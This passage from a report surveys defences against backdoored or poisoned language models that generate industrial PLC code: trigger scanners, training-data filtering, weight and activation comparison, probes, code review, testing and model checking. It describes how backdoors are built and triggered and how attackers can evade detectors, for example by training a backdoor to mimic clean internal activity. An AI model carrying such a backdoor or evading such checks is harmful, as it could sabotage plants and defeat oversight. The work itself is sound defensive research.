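The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoor the researchers made themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore approximate versions of its trigger. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters.

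Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo built a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by a particular phrase. A search for suspicious phrases would miss it. Tests that used only short questions might also never activate the backdoor, and an engineer working on a large controller project with long inputs might activate it by accident.

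If a tester cannot get the model to output its poisoned examples, the tester has to guess the trigger. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) tried to find unknown triggers by starting from random text and repeatedly making whichever change most improved a measure of suspicious internal behaviour. The search never succeeded, because the measure hardly changes until the text already resembles the trigger. However, when the real trigger was in a list of 192 candidates, the same measure ranked it first for every backdoored model. The measure is therefore useful for checking a specific suspicion, for example after an incident, but not for screening a model that nobody has reason to suspect.

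### Statistical checks on training data

A vendor that fine-tunes a model can look for poisoned examples before it releases anything. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied a widely used method based on the idea that poisoned examples share something that clean ones lack. The tester converts each example into a list of numbers that represents it inside a model, then finds the direction in which these lists vary most. Each example receives an outlier score:

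outlier score = ((example − average of all examples) · main direction of variation)²

The tester removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model on the rest. Later versions of the method use several directions instead of one. The tester has to choose how many directions to use and what share of the data to remove.

Le and colleagues tested this against three kinds of trigger, with 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the training data poisoned. Without a defence, all nine attacks worked every time. In six of the nine cases, other settings worked better than the ones researchers normally use. With one type of trigger and 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack worked every time under the normal settings but only 4.29 per cent of the time under the best ones. With 10 per cent poisoned, the same attack worked 99.02 per cent of the time even under the best settings.

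The best settings depend on how much of the data is poisoned, which the vendor doesn't know. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack's average success rate was 10.8 per cent when the tester used ten or more directions and 97.8 per cent with three or fewer. With 5 or 10 per cent poisoned, fewer directions worked slightly better. The share of poisoned examples that the method removed was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived, presumably because the few that remained could be enough to teach the model the backdoor.

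These results come from models that summarise Python code, most of them small and several years old. On a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, better settings halved the success rate of two attacks, but the third still worked every time. The method also removed 10 or 15 per cent of the training data in the main experiments. A company that has collected scarce Structured Text examples would be reluctant to lose that many, especially as most of them would be clean if the poison were rare.

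An attacker may need a share far smaller than 1 per cent, since the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted were a tiny fraction of the pre-training data. Le and colleagues did not test shares that small. A vendor of PLC tools could have its engineers read the examples that the method marks as unusual before deleting any of them.

### Comparing weights and internal activity

A tester who has a clean model can compare its internals with those of the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed the weights of clean models. This method flagged every backdoored model in the study.

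But the detector also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how much each example changes the weights. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors. The models were small, and for one of the three model families, the alarm threshold rested on a single clean model. A company that fine-tunes on PLC code will have its own training setup, so it would need to check the detector on clean models trained the same way.

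Haselhorst and colleagues compare internal activity instead. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect normally processes text, but not its hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts don't activate it. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten test prompts and measure how far their internal activity differs:

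z = (average difference for the group − average difference for ordinary prompts) ÷ standard deviation for ordinary prompts

A z-score above 1.645 puts a group in roughly the top 5 per cent. When Haselhorst and colleagues supplied the real triggers, all eight backdoored models scored far above this, from about 7 to 205. An auditor wouldn't have the trigger, but related prompts can also stand out. For instance, one model's backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts that were merely about Harry Potter scored 6.06, which could lead an auditor to investigate further.

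This worked partly because the researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. Testers looking for a backdoor in an industrial tool would probably have to include many realistic PLC requests in their prompts. If the trigger were an arbitrary string of characters, there would be no related prompts to help them find it. The method also gave only a weak signal for political censorship in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so it might miss an unintended bias like the one CrowdStrike reported.

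A company that runs a model can also monitor the model's internal activity as it answers requests, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the activity that accompanies bad behaviour. Researchers measure probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 0.99 on deliberately built sleeper agents, even when the probes' training examples did not contain the trigger. It warns that the same signs may be absent in another family of models, or in a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

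The TrojAI results suggest that backdoors would be difficult to detect in models that write control code. Reese and colleagues report that probes had an average AUROC of 0.998 for backdoors whose malicious output came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those whose output could come anywhere later. In a PLC tool, the trigger might be in a project file and the payload many lines into the program. The testers also trained the probes using knowledge of the triggers, which a vendor would not have.

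Detecting a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, on models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. When the triggers were already known, these components separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the components that detected a trigger did not always control the response, so a vendor that suppressed them could leave the backdoor working.

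### How much a clean result is worth

A clean scan would be strong evidence if the published detection rates applied to the model in question. Suppose that a share p of models have a backdoor, and that a scanner finds a share d of those and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan is then:

p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor and the scanner finds 88 per cent of them, a clean scan reduces the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured about that detection rate for fixed phrases. If the scanner finds 10 per cent, the chance falls only to 0.9 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate for a backdoor whose creator has read about the scanner and prepared for it.

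Backdoors that work less reliably can be harder to detect. In one round of the TrojAI programme, the four best detectors distinguished perfectly between clean language models and those with backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 further models whose backdoors worked less often, the same detectors did about as well as guessing in the worst case. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors reduced detection only slightly. STBack's average success rate of 82.92 per cent would have fallen below the original test set's 95 per cent threshold.

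Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade their detector. They trained the Harry Potter backdoor while keeping the model's internal activity close to that of a clean model, and concluded that this weakens the backdoor. In one version, however, the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, while the score of the related prompts fell to 1.64, just below the top-5-per-cent line. That version also misfired on 8 per cent of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which might have exposed it in other ways. An attacker who needs only one harmful program to reach a plant might accept a weaker backdoor and some misfires in order to evade the detector.

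Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model that writes PLC code, and the models behind leading commercial tools are probably much larger than the ones they tested. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Haselhorst and colleagues say that a clean result does not prove a model is free of tampering, and they recommend using their method alongside other audits.

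Scanning is still useful for a vendor building on someone else's model. It can expose careless attacks and puts more constraints on careful attackers, and it costs little compared with training. Records of who trained the model add a different kind of evidence, and checks on the generated program can catch a payload whether or not the model was the source. A clean scan applies only to the weights examined, so the vendor has to scan again after replacing or fine-tuning the model.

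## Reviewing and testing generated control code

Engineers can check a generated program without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, but most of the usual checks are designed to show that the program does what the customer asked for. The tank program could contain a payload and still pass these checks, because it would start the pump at 40 per cent and stop it at 60 on almost every day of the year. To find the payload, engineers have to look for behaviour that nobody asked for.

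### Reading the code

In a peer review, a second engineer reads the program alongside the written specification. Reviewers often look for the code that fulfils each requirement. This is a good way to find missing functions, but reviewers can easily overlook a payload because no requirement leads to it. Tracing each piece of code back to a requirement takes longer but eventually brings the reviewer to the payload.

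Experienced reviewers also know where their colleagues tend to make mistakes. Ryu et al. point out that deliberately inserted flaws don't follow those patterns, and that a flaw can be a single character swapped for another that looks almost identical on screen. A Structured Text compiler would probably reject most of these lookalike characters, but it would accept a wrong digit.

Comparing the program with its previous version shows every changed character. If an engineer asked for a new alarm and the model also changed the pump's stop level, the comparison would show it. This works best for small changes to a program that people already trust. It doesn't help with a new program, and it won't reveal a payload that was already in the old version, because unchanged lines don't appear. The comparison should also cover libraries, initial values and device settings, since the model may have altered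 something outside the block it was asked to edit.

### Static analysis

Static analysis tools check a program without running it. They can list blocks that nothing calls, branches that can never run, and outputs that the program sets in more than one place. Outputs set in more than one place are a useful lead, because a payload that takes over a pump has to set an output that the legitimate logic also sets. But a payload can avoid this by changing a value that the legitimate logic relies on. The tools also can't detect that a value of 96 should be 60 unless someone has given them the permitted range.

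Rules can also include facts about equipment. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (Rashid, Hira and Rath, 2026) presents PROTEUS-OT, a tool that checks whether the communication library in a Python script suits the make of controller the script is for. A script for a Schneider controller might, for instance, use a library written for Siemens's protocol. A check for invented packages would miss this error because the library is real.

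The researchers ran the tool on 883 scripts written by language models and found an unsuitable library in 180 (20.4 per cent). Some scripts named more than one vendor, which made the intended target unclear. Of the 833 that named only one, 118 (14.2 per cent) called a communication function in a library not documented for that vendor. The figure depends on how the vendor is identified, and the researchers used file names. Among 318 scripts whose code also named a vendor, 23.9 per cent had an unsuitable library when the vendor was taken from the file name, and 11.6 per cent when it was taken from the code.

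These programs came from an earlier study in which models wrote attacks on PLCs, so 14.2 per cent is not an error rate for engineering tools. PROTEUS-OT covers only 7 of 24 common libraries, and three ways of disguising the use of a library evaded it every time. Rashid and colleagues say it addresses mistakes, not an adversary who knows how it works. The approach could still be useful in a plant, where engineers could write similar rules for the permitted range of each set point.

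Rashid and colleagues also tried to distinguish machine-written scripts from human ones. A simple classifier separated them perfectly, but the result was an artefact of how the files had been saved, since about 95 per cent of the human files ended with a line break and none of the generated ones did. The human files were also mostly library code and tests, while the generated ones were standalone scripts. A plant that wants to know whether a contractor used a model would do better to ask than to rely on such a classifier.

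### Simulation and bench tests

A test that runs the program has to check the outputs at the right moment. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 301 Structured Text tasks that compares each generated program with a correct one after every scan. Eight models, each using four methods, made 9,632 attempts, of which 84 per cent compiled and 72 per cent behaved correctly. When the models wrote code directly, without extra checks, their success rate fell from 87 per cent on tasks whose correct program had at most 20 lines to 49 per cent on those with more than 80.

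Some of the errors were brief. One program, meant to pass values along a row of four memory bits, gave wrong outputs on two scans before a reset corrected it. Of 157 faulty programs, checking only the last scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. A payload that acts briefly could escape detection in the same way. Two wrong scans might affect a fast machine, though a pump would hardly respond to them.

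Chen and colleagues had a correct program for every task, which a plant usually doesn't have when it commissions something new. But when a model rewrites an existing program, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare them scan by scan. They would need to investigate every difference the requested change doesn't explain.

Comparing outputs doesn't show how a machine would respond to them. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected generated programs to a simulated plant that reacts to each command. One program signalled a gripper to close, waited for a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper was slow, the lift rose without the workpiece. The commands were in the right order, so someone reading the code might have missed the problem.

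GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of the easy cases but only 24.5 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Even among programs that passed a basic check of format and connections, 37 per cent of cases failed or broke a safety rule, so a deliberate fault would not stand out among the accidental ones.

A simulation also shows only the effects that someone has modelled. PLCWorld represents how quickly devices respond but not contact forces, so it would not show a payload wearing out a bearing. Kim and colleagues have not checked PLCWorld against measurements from real equipment.

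In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real PLC to a computer that simulates the plant's signals. *Automated Real-Time Testing (ARTT) for Embedded Control Systems (ECS)* describes such a bench for PLCs from two manufacturers, with software that also operated the control screens and recorded faults. Because the bench runs the compiled program on the actual controller, it could expose a change made after the source review. These tests are slower than a software simulation, which can skip through timers that a real PLC has to run in real time.

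### Acceptance tests

A supplier usually demonstrates the finished system to the customer in a factory acceptance test before shipping it, and again in a site acceptance test after installation. Under IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024), the international standard for these tests, they are meant to show that the system meets its specification. The 2006 edition also covers a site integration test, which checks that the subsystems work together. The checklists in an IEC forerunner to the standard cover the software inventory, alarms, operator displays and a comparison of each function with its diagram.

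An inventory could reveal an unexpected program, and an alarm test could reveal a broken alarm. But a payload that leaves every specified function intact until its trigger occurs would pass all of these tests. The current standard also excludes safety instrumented systems and security, so engineers have to test those separately.

The supplier records any faults on a "punch list" and may correct some of them after the factory test has ended. An engineer in a hurry could well ask an AI assistant for these corrections, and a payload hidden in one would miss most of the testing. Later modifications carry the same risk. The plant should at least compare versions again and repeat the tests for every function that depends on the changed code.

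### How many tests would find a rare trigger?

Suppose that each random test has a probability p of activating the payload. It then misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

chance that at least one test activates the payload = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| p | Chance with 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
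| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 3 million |

If each test has a small probability p of setting off a hidden trigger, a 95 per cent chance of setting it off at least once takes about 3/p tests. For a p of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 tests, which would take three weeks on a test bench at one minute each. A simulator that runs a thousand tests a second would finish them in half a minute.

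However, the attacker needs the trigger to occur in the plant, which limits how rare it can be. If each test represents a minute of ordinary operation, the plant runs the equivalent of 1,440 tests a day, and a condition with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur about once a week. A payload that activates about once a year would require p to be roughly 1 in 526,000. The fast simulator could reach a 95 per cent chance of finding it in under half an hour.

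That calculation assumes that the tests resemble the plant, and an attacker would look for conditions where they don't. If a payload waits for a certain number of running hours, p is zero in every shorter test, no matter how many are run. p is also zero if the trigger is a combination of faults that the simulator cannot produce. Repeating similar tests doesn't help much, because the formula assumes that tests are independent. Activating the payload is also only useful if the test can detect that something is wrong.

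### Coverage and unexplained branches

Engineers can improve on random testing by measuring which parts of the program the tests have run. *Can Pairwise Testing Perform Comparably to Manually Handcrafted Testing* (2017) defines full branch coverage of a PLC program as making every branch both true and false at least once during testing. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) studied 37 train-control programs whose engineers said their certification process involves high branch coverage.

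A coverage report can help reveal a hidden payload even when tests don't trigger it. If each random test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the payload, a thousand tests will fail to trigger it about 90 per cent of the time. If the payload has its own branch, the report will then list that branch as never run. An engineer can read the branch and ask which requirement it serves. If nobody can identify one, the branch should not be deployed in the plant.

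The list may be long, because legitimate programs also contain many branches for broken sensors and other rare faults. A payload disguised as fault handling would be hard to tell apart from them. Asking the model to explain a suspicious branch isn't enough, since a tampered model could generate a plausible but false reason. The explanation should come from the specification or from someone who knows the equipment.

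Engineers then need tests that reach the remaining branches. Random inputs often miss them, as *Shift-Left High-Level Synthesis Verification via Knowledge-Augmented LLM Agent* (2026) notes about hardware design. Symbolic execution instead treats the inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions along a path through the program and uses a solver to find values that satisfy them. If a branch runs only when the level is exactly 57.3 per cent and a certain valve is closed, the solver can find those values directly. *A Survey of Static Formal Methods for Building Dependable Industrial Automation Systems* (2021) describes a tool that generates tests for PLC programs in this way. Generating these tests becomes harder when a branch depends on what happened over thousands of earlier scans. Formal verification aims to check every possible case.

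Full branch coverage can still miss a payload that has no branch of its own. For example, a wrong stop level is part of a line that runs every day, so tests can run that line without revealing the error. Branch coverage can also miss an extra condition inside an existing decision, because tests can take both branches without that condition affecting the result. Stricter coverage measures count each condition separately.

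Mutation testing checks whether the tests would notice a wrong value. Engineers make small deliberate changes to a program, called mutants, and count how many the tests detect:

mutation score = mutants detected ÷ all mutants

*STMutants* (Kabir, Islam and Lou, 2026) provides 108 such mutants of 11 Structured Text programs. Most change a constant or a comparison, for example by replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than". A test suite that misses many of these would probably also miss a wrong pump limit.

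Three language models wrote tests for the programs and then predicted which mutants the tests would detect. Kabir and colleagues report accuracies of 86.1, 94.4 and 86.1 per cent. The mutants imitate the mistakes of a competent programmer, so a good score is weak evidence that the tests would activate a branch somebody added on purpose.

### Do developers notice poisoned suggestions?

People are not always careful even with an honest assistant. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) found that people who used one wrote less secure code on most tasks and were more likely to think their insecure answers were secure. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports that the study had 47 participants. It also cites another study that found little added risk, with assistant users introducing critical flaws at a rate no more than 10 per cent higher than people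 without one.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed test of a poisoned assistant, reported in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. They divided 30 professional developers from three companies into three groups of ten. One group had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description, another had a poisoned tool that completed code as they typed, and the third had no AI tool. The developers worked on three Python tasks and did not know that the tools were poisoned. The poisoned tools were designed to introduce four security flaws into the code.

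Developers who used the tool that wrote code from a description had the planted flaw in their code in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for those who used the completion tool. Developers using the completion tool tended to start from web examples, so the tool influenced their code less. In all but one case across the three groups, the finished code did what the task required, so it would have passed a functional test.

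However, the poisoning didn't cause all the insecure code. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote a database query that an intruder could exploit, the same number as in the group whose tool wrote the query for them. But all ten developers in the group with that tool used an insecure encryption key, compared with four of the nine who completed the encryption task without a tool.

Security specialists did no better overall than other developers. Across the two poisoned tools, the specialists accepted the planted flaw in 20 of 32 cases and the other developers in 26 of 48. Many participants said in interviews that they had concentrated on whether the code worked, and some blamed a lack of time. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 students and developers, and about 92 per cent of those who answered a follow-up question had not heard of poisoning attacks on coding tools.

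Smaller studies had similar results. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), nine of ten participants accepted at least one of two planted payloads. In Ryu and colleagues' study, 17 of 21 participants let injected flaws through.

A payload would probably get through a company's full process less often than these studies suggest. The participants were software developers and students, not control engineers, the tasks were not their real work, and no colleague reviewed the result. Someone who has run a pump for years might notice a wrong limit at once, although An and colleagues' harmful PLC programs were more than 95 per cent similar in meaning to harmless ones.

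One developer in Oh and colleagues' study avoided the poisoned tool on one task because she noticed that seeing its answer stopped her from considering other answers. A reviewer could apply the same idea by writing down the expected limits and outputs before opening the generated code. For the tank, the reviewer would note that the pump should stop at 60 per cent, then look for everything in the code that can keep it running.

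### A second model as reviewer

A second model can review far more code than an engineer has time to read. The best test of this kind of review on control code is SAFEPLC, from *Fine-Tune LLMs for PLC Code Security* (2025). The paper fine-tuned three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to find five kinds of flaw in Structured Text, including logic bombs and unchecked inputs, and tested them on 500 flawed programs and 100 safe ones.

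Fine-tuning raised the share of flawed programs detected by the best model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder, from 31.2 to 85.2 per cent, and 98.8 per cent of the fine-tuned model's warnings were correct. The other two fine-tuned models detected 75.2 and 45.2 per cent of the flawed programs.

The 98.8 per cent figure would be much lower in practice, because five-sixths of the test programs were flawed. The figure implies that the model wrongly flagged about 5 of the 100 safe programs. At that rate, in a plant where 1 program in 1,000 contained a payload, the model would raise nearly 60 false alarms for every payload it caught, and engineers might soon stop reading the warnings.

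The test may also have been too easy. Other language models wrote the flawed programs, and in the published example of a logic bomb, a variable name contains the word "sabotage". The researchers removed comments so that the models would have to judge the logic, but they do not mention changing variable names. A real attacker would choose a more innocent name. The researchers also acknowledge that the models may be less accurate when a flaw depends on complicated timing, because they read the program without running it.

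General models can review code too. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that Claude Code consistently identified common vulnerabilities in a set of generated automation scripts, and describes such tools' ability to review security as meaningful but limited. Common vulnerabilities have a recognisable form, but a pump limit may be dangerous in only one plant.

A more basic concern is that the reviewer may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the code. Kim and colleagues found an example in a system that used GPT-5.5 to write both a program and the properties for checking it. The program was supposed to make a gripper hand a workpiece to a receiver. Both the code and the properties required the gripper to hold the workpiece until its arrival was confirmed, but the workpiece could not arrive until the gripper let go. The program therefore passed its own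 checks but could never complete the handover.

If two reviewers each miss 15 per cent of payloads, both miss only about 2 per cent when their misses are unrelated, but the full 15 per cent when they always miss the same ones. In practice, their misses probably overlap in part. Models from different companies may share training data and errors. Churilov's five models, for example, all invented the same 104 package names.

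Having the same model test its code in a fresh conversation gives less independence than using a different model. Chen and colleagues had a model write code in one conversation and tests in another, and kept the tests out of the first. Together with repairing compile errors and choosing among several candidates, this raised the share of correct programs from 74.6 to 83.3 per cent, so it helps with ordinary mistakes. If the model has a backdoor, though, the specification given to both conversations may contain the trigger, and the model could then write tests that avoid the payload.

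A plant is more likely to catch a hidden payload if the reviewing model has a different origin from the coding tool and receives the written specification without the coding tool's explanation of the code. The plant should also remove comments from the program, since they could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. Asking the reviewer which requirement each branch serves is more useful than asking whether the program is safe, because an engineer can check each answer against the specification.

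## Proving that control code meets its safety requirements

Model checking is a form of formal verification in which software examines every state a program can reach, including rare ones that random tests can miss. If the check finishes, it either proves that the program satisfies a stated property or gives an example of the property failing. The proof covers only that property and a simplified model of the program, so a hidden payload can go undetected by violating a different property or by relying on something the model leaves out.

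### Checking a tank program

Suppose that the tank has an inlet valve, which must be closed whenever the level reaches a high limit of 90 per cent. The program closes the valve at 90 per cent, opens it below 40 and otherwise leaves it as it was:

```
IF Level >= 90 THEN
    Valve := FALSE;
ELSIF Level < 40 THEN
    Valve := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

The model checker first translates the program into states and transitions. A state here is the level reading and the valve command at the end of a scan. If the reading is a whole number from 0 to 100, there are 101 × 2 = 202 possible states. A transition is one scan, in which the program takes a new reading and moves to the next state. The checker usually allows the sensor to give any reading on any scan, so the proof doesn't depend on assumptions about how the water level changes.

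The engineer then states the property. In words, it is that at the end of every scan, if the level reading is 90 per cent or more, the valve command is "closed". In linear temporal logic, a notation for describing behaviour over time, this becomes:

G (Level ≥ 90 → ¬Valve)

G means "in every state from now on", the arrow means "implies", and ¬ means "not". The property refers to the end of the scan because a value that is wrong only mid-scan never reaches the valve.

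The checker starts with the valve closed, tries all 101 readings and records the resulting states. It then does the same from each new state until it finds no more. For this program, it finds 151 states in the first two scans and no new ones in the third. No sequence of readings leads to the other 51 states, in which the valve is either open at 90 per cent or above or closed below 40 per cent. None of the 151 reachable states breaks the property, so the property holds however long the program runs.

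Now suppose that the program contains a hidden branch that prevents the valve from closing under one rare combination of operating mode and equipment status. The model needs extra variables for these, and the checker tries every combination of their values. It returns this sequence:

| Scan | Level reading | Rare combination | Valve command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Absent | Open |
| 2 | 90 | Present | Open |

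A counterexample is a sequence of inputs that leads from the start of the program to a state that breaks the safety property. A model checker can find this sequence even if that combination of inputs rarely occurs in the plant. The counterexample also shows the engineer what triggers the payload.

The valve would stay open even if the level rose slowly, so the result still matters although a real tank cannot go from 20 to 90 per cent in one scan. Adding a model of the tank would rule out impossible jumps, but the proof would then depend on that model being right.

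Listing states one by one is practical only for small programs. Many tools instead turn the program into logical formulas and pass them to a solver. Bounded model checking does this for a fixed number of scans, so it can find violations within those scans but cannot rule out later ones. A method called k-induction can extend the proof to every scan. It shows that the property holds for the first k scans, and that whenever it holds for k scans in a row, it also holds for the next one. For the tank, k = 1 is enough, because the program closes the valve at 90 per cent whatever happened before.

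### Finding hidden payloads

Dantas used bounded model checking and k-induction in a tool that found all 30 logic bombs in a test collection. The existing translation left out the contents of function blocks, where the bombs were, so the harmful and harmless programs produced essentially the same model and no property could have distinguished them. Dantas added the missing logic. This matters to anyone buying a verification tool, because a proof about an incomplete translation can look just like a proof about the whole program.

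The tool checked that each scan finishes within a limit, which catches payloads that stop the controller from responding. It also checked that outputs follow safety rules, such as a rule that two actuators must never run together. It proved 29 of the 30 harmless programs free of payloads that would violate either kind of requirement. It could not reach a verdict on the last one because k-induction sometimes fails even when a program is safe.

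Disguising the trigger did not hide the payload from the tool. Dantas wrote one payload in five ways that behaved identically, and the tool found all five, whereas a simple search for suspicious patterns found only the plainest. Dantas built the pattern search as a stand-in, so the comparison is weak evidence about any particular rival product. But model checkers in general work out what code does, which is why rewriting the same behaviour didn't hide it.

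The results were more mixed on programs modelled on a water treatment plant, which use continuous measurements as well as on-off signals. The tool detected 149 of 150 payloads and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless programs, but it had to approximate some parts of the programs that it could not translate exactly. With exact translation alone, it detected 75. On a newer version of the collection, whose payloads included nonlinear arithmetic, even the approximate method detected only 73 of 150, because the solver ran out of time. A plant that uses such a tool should treat an unfinished check as a reason to review the code, since the tool has neither found a payload nor ruled one out.

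Dantas also acknowledges that the tool would miss a payload that lets every scan finish and breaks none of the stated properties.

### What a proof leaves out

The most obvious gap is a property that nobody stated. A program that satisfies the tank property could still open and close the valve until it wears out, or show operators a false level. Engineers would need a separate property to rule out each of these. A program that never opened the valve would also satisfy the tank property, so they should also check that the program can perform its intended actions. In computation tree logic, another common notation, EF Valve means that some sequence of scans leads to an open valve.

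Attackers can exploit these omissions. *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on control logic and formal defences against them, describes research in which an attacker infers a detector's rules and then changes a variable that those rules don't protect. One remedy, which Dantas leaves to future work, is to prove that a suspect program gives the same outputs as a trusted one on every scan. This would reveal a payload without anyone having to predict what it does, but it requires a trusted version.

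Proving the tank property does not protect against false sensor values, because the property refers to the level reading and not to the water itself. If the sensor sticks at 70 per cent while the tank fills, the program can leave the valve open without violating the property. The tank would then overflow even though the proof was correct, unless a device that does not rely on the reading, such as a separate level switch, shut off the inlet.

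Timing is also hard to model. The tank model counts scans, but a real valve might take 20 seconds to close, and the tank would keep filling in the meantime. Timers in a program can also prevent the checker from reaching a verdict. *SemaPLC*, which describes a tool that writes and tests PLC code, reports that a widely used verifier could not reach a verdict on any of the 174 properties of 32 generated programs that contained a common type of timer. For programs without timers, it reached a verdict on roughly three-quarters or more of the properties. This is a serious limitation because control programs often use timers, for instance to let a pump run down before restarting. *SoK* adds that research on programs running several tasks at once has mostly checked whether they finish on time, and has neglected attacks that work through data the tasks share.

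Most checkers examine source code, but the controller runs a compiled program on its own firmware. A change to the compiler or firmware could make a valve behave differently without altering the source. The Triton malware worked below the source level. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) examines the difference between a verified program and the device that runs it in PLCs built on open hardware.

A much simpler version of this problem occurs when someone edits the code after the check. SemaPLC discards all earlier results whenever the code changes, and uses a hash to confirm that the file it delivers is the one that last compiled. *SoK* also recommends running checks on a dedicated device separate from the engineering workstation, and gives the example of a research system that sits between the workstation and the PLC and verifies the compiled program. Such a device would catch a change made on a compromised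 workstation, but it could still check only the properties someone had stated, and would have the usual limits on timing.

The plant may behave in ways the model doesn't include. For example, a worn valve can leak when closed, or a second pipe may feed the tank. *SoK* reports that most research has modelled the program without the physical process. One exception is a proof that combined a Structured Text program with equations for a water treatment testbed, but the method could handle only a single task with on-off logic.

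### Safety properties and security properties

A safety property describes something the process must never do, such as overflow a tank. Security properties also cover harm that leaves the process safe. *SoK* divides them into confidentiality, integrity and availability. A payload that overfills the tank violates integrity, and a good safety property would catch it. The same property would miss a payload that copies production data to an unused output, which violates confidentiality, or one that makes the scan run too long, which violates availability.

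*SoK* found that formal defences had concentrated on integrity. In many studies, researchers wrote safety properties by hand and tried them on a few simple programs. The focus on integrity is understandable, since an overflowing tank is worse than a leaked recipe in most plants. But it means a program with many proven safety properties may have been checked very little for deliberate misuse.

Simplifying the model can leave a payload unexamined. To save time, a checker removes variables that cannot affect the property it is checking. If a payload only copies data to an unused output, the checker can correctly remove it when proving a property about an inlet valve. The proof is valid, but the payload is still in the program. *SoK* calls for research into whether removed code could be malicious. In the meantime, engineers could have the tool list any code that it removed for every property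 it checked. Some of that code will be harmless, such as code that formats messages for a screen, but someone should be able to explain why the rest is there.

A tool can automatically check properties that require no knowledge of the plant. Examples in *SoK* include operating modes that must not be active together and modes that the program can never reach. Automatic checks can also find an output controlled by two timers, which might make it switch on and off unpredictably. According to the review, an attacker can pass off such a fault as a beginner's mistake. The checker would report it either way, so the engineer can fix it without judging anyone's intentions.

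### Systems that generate and verify code

In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) presented what they believe was the first system to combine a language model with external code verifiers in a repeating loop. The model produces a design and then code in Structured Text. A syntax checker and the nuXmv model checker return any errors to the model, and an engineer can also give feedback. The system raised the share of successful generations from 47 to 72 per cent, and experts' average rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10.

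LLM4PLC applied the model checker to the design, so the final code could still differ from what had been checked. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) verifies the code itself. Its agents include one that writes the program, one that validates it and one that suggests repairs. Liu and colleagues tested the system on 23 tasks with formal properties that people had checked. With GPT-4o, every program compiled, but only 8 of 16 easy programs and 2 of 7 medium ones passed verification. LLM4PLC passed at most 2 of the easy tasks, though Liu and colleagues had automated its steps in which an engineer would normally help.

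Later systems did better. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPLC*, gave the model examples and documentation for each vendor's version of the language, and used the vendors' own compilers to find errors. AutoPLC passed formal verification on 78 per cent of the same 23 tasks, at an average cost of $0.13 per task on a larger benchmark. The developers of SemaPLC then compared all four systems in 2026 on 117 tasks, using seven language models. They counted a program as passing if it satisfied at least 80 per cent of its properties:

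| System | Average pass rate across seven models | Pass rate with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

The 80 per cent threshold is reasonable for measuring how well models write code, but it is too low for finding payloads. If the tank program had five properties and failed only the one about the high limit, it would still pass. A plant would have to require programs to satisfy every property. The pass rates also understate the quality of some programs, because the comparison counted properties without a verdict as failures.

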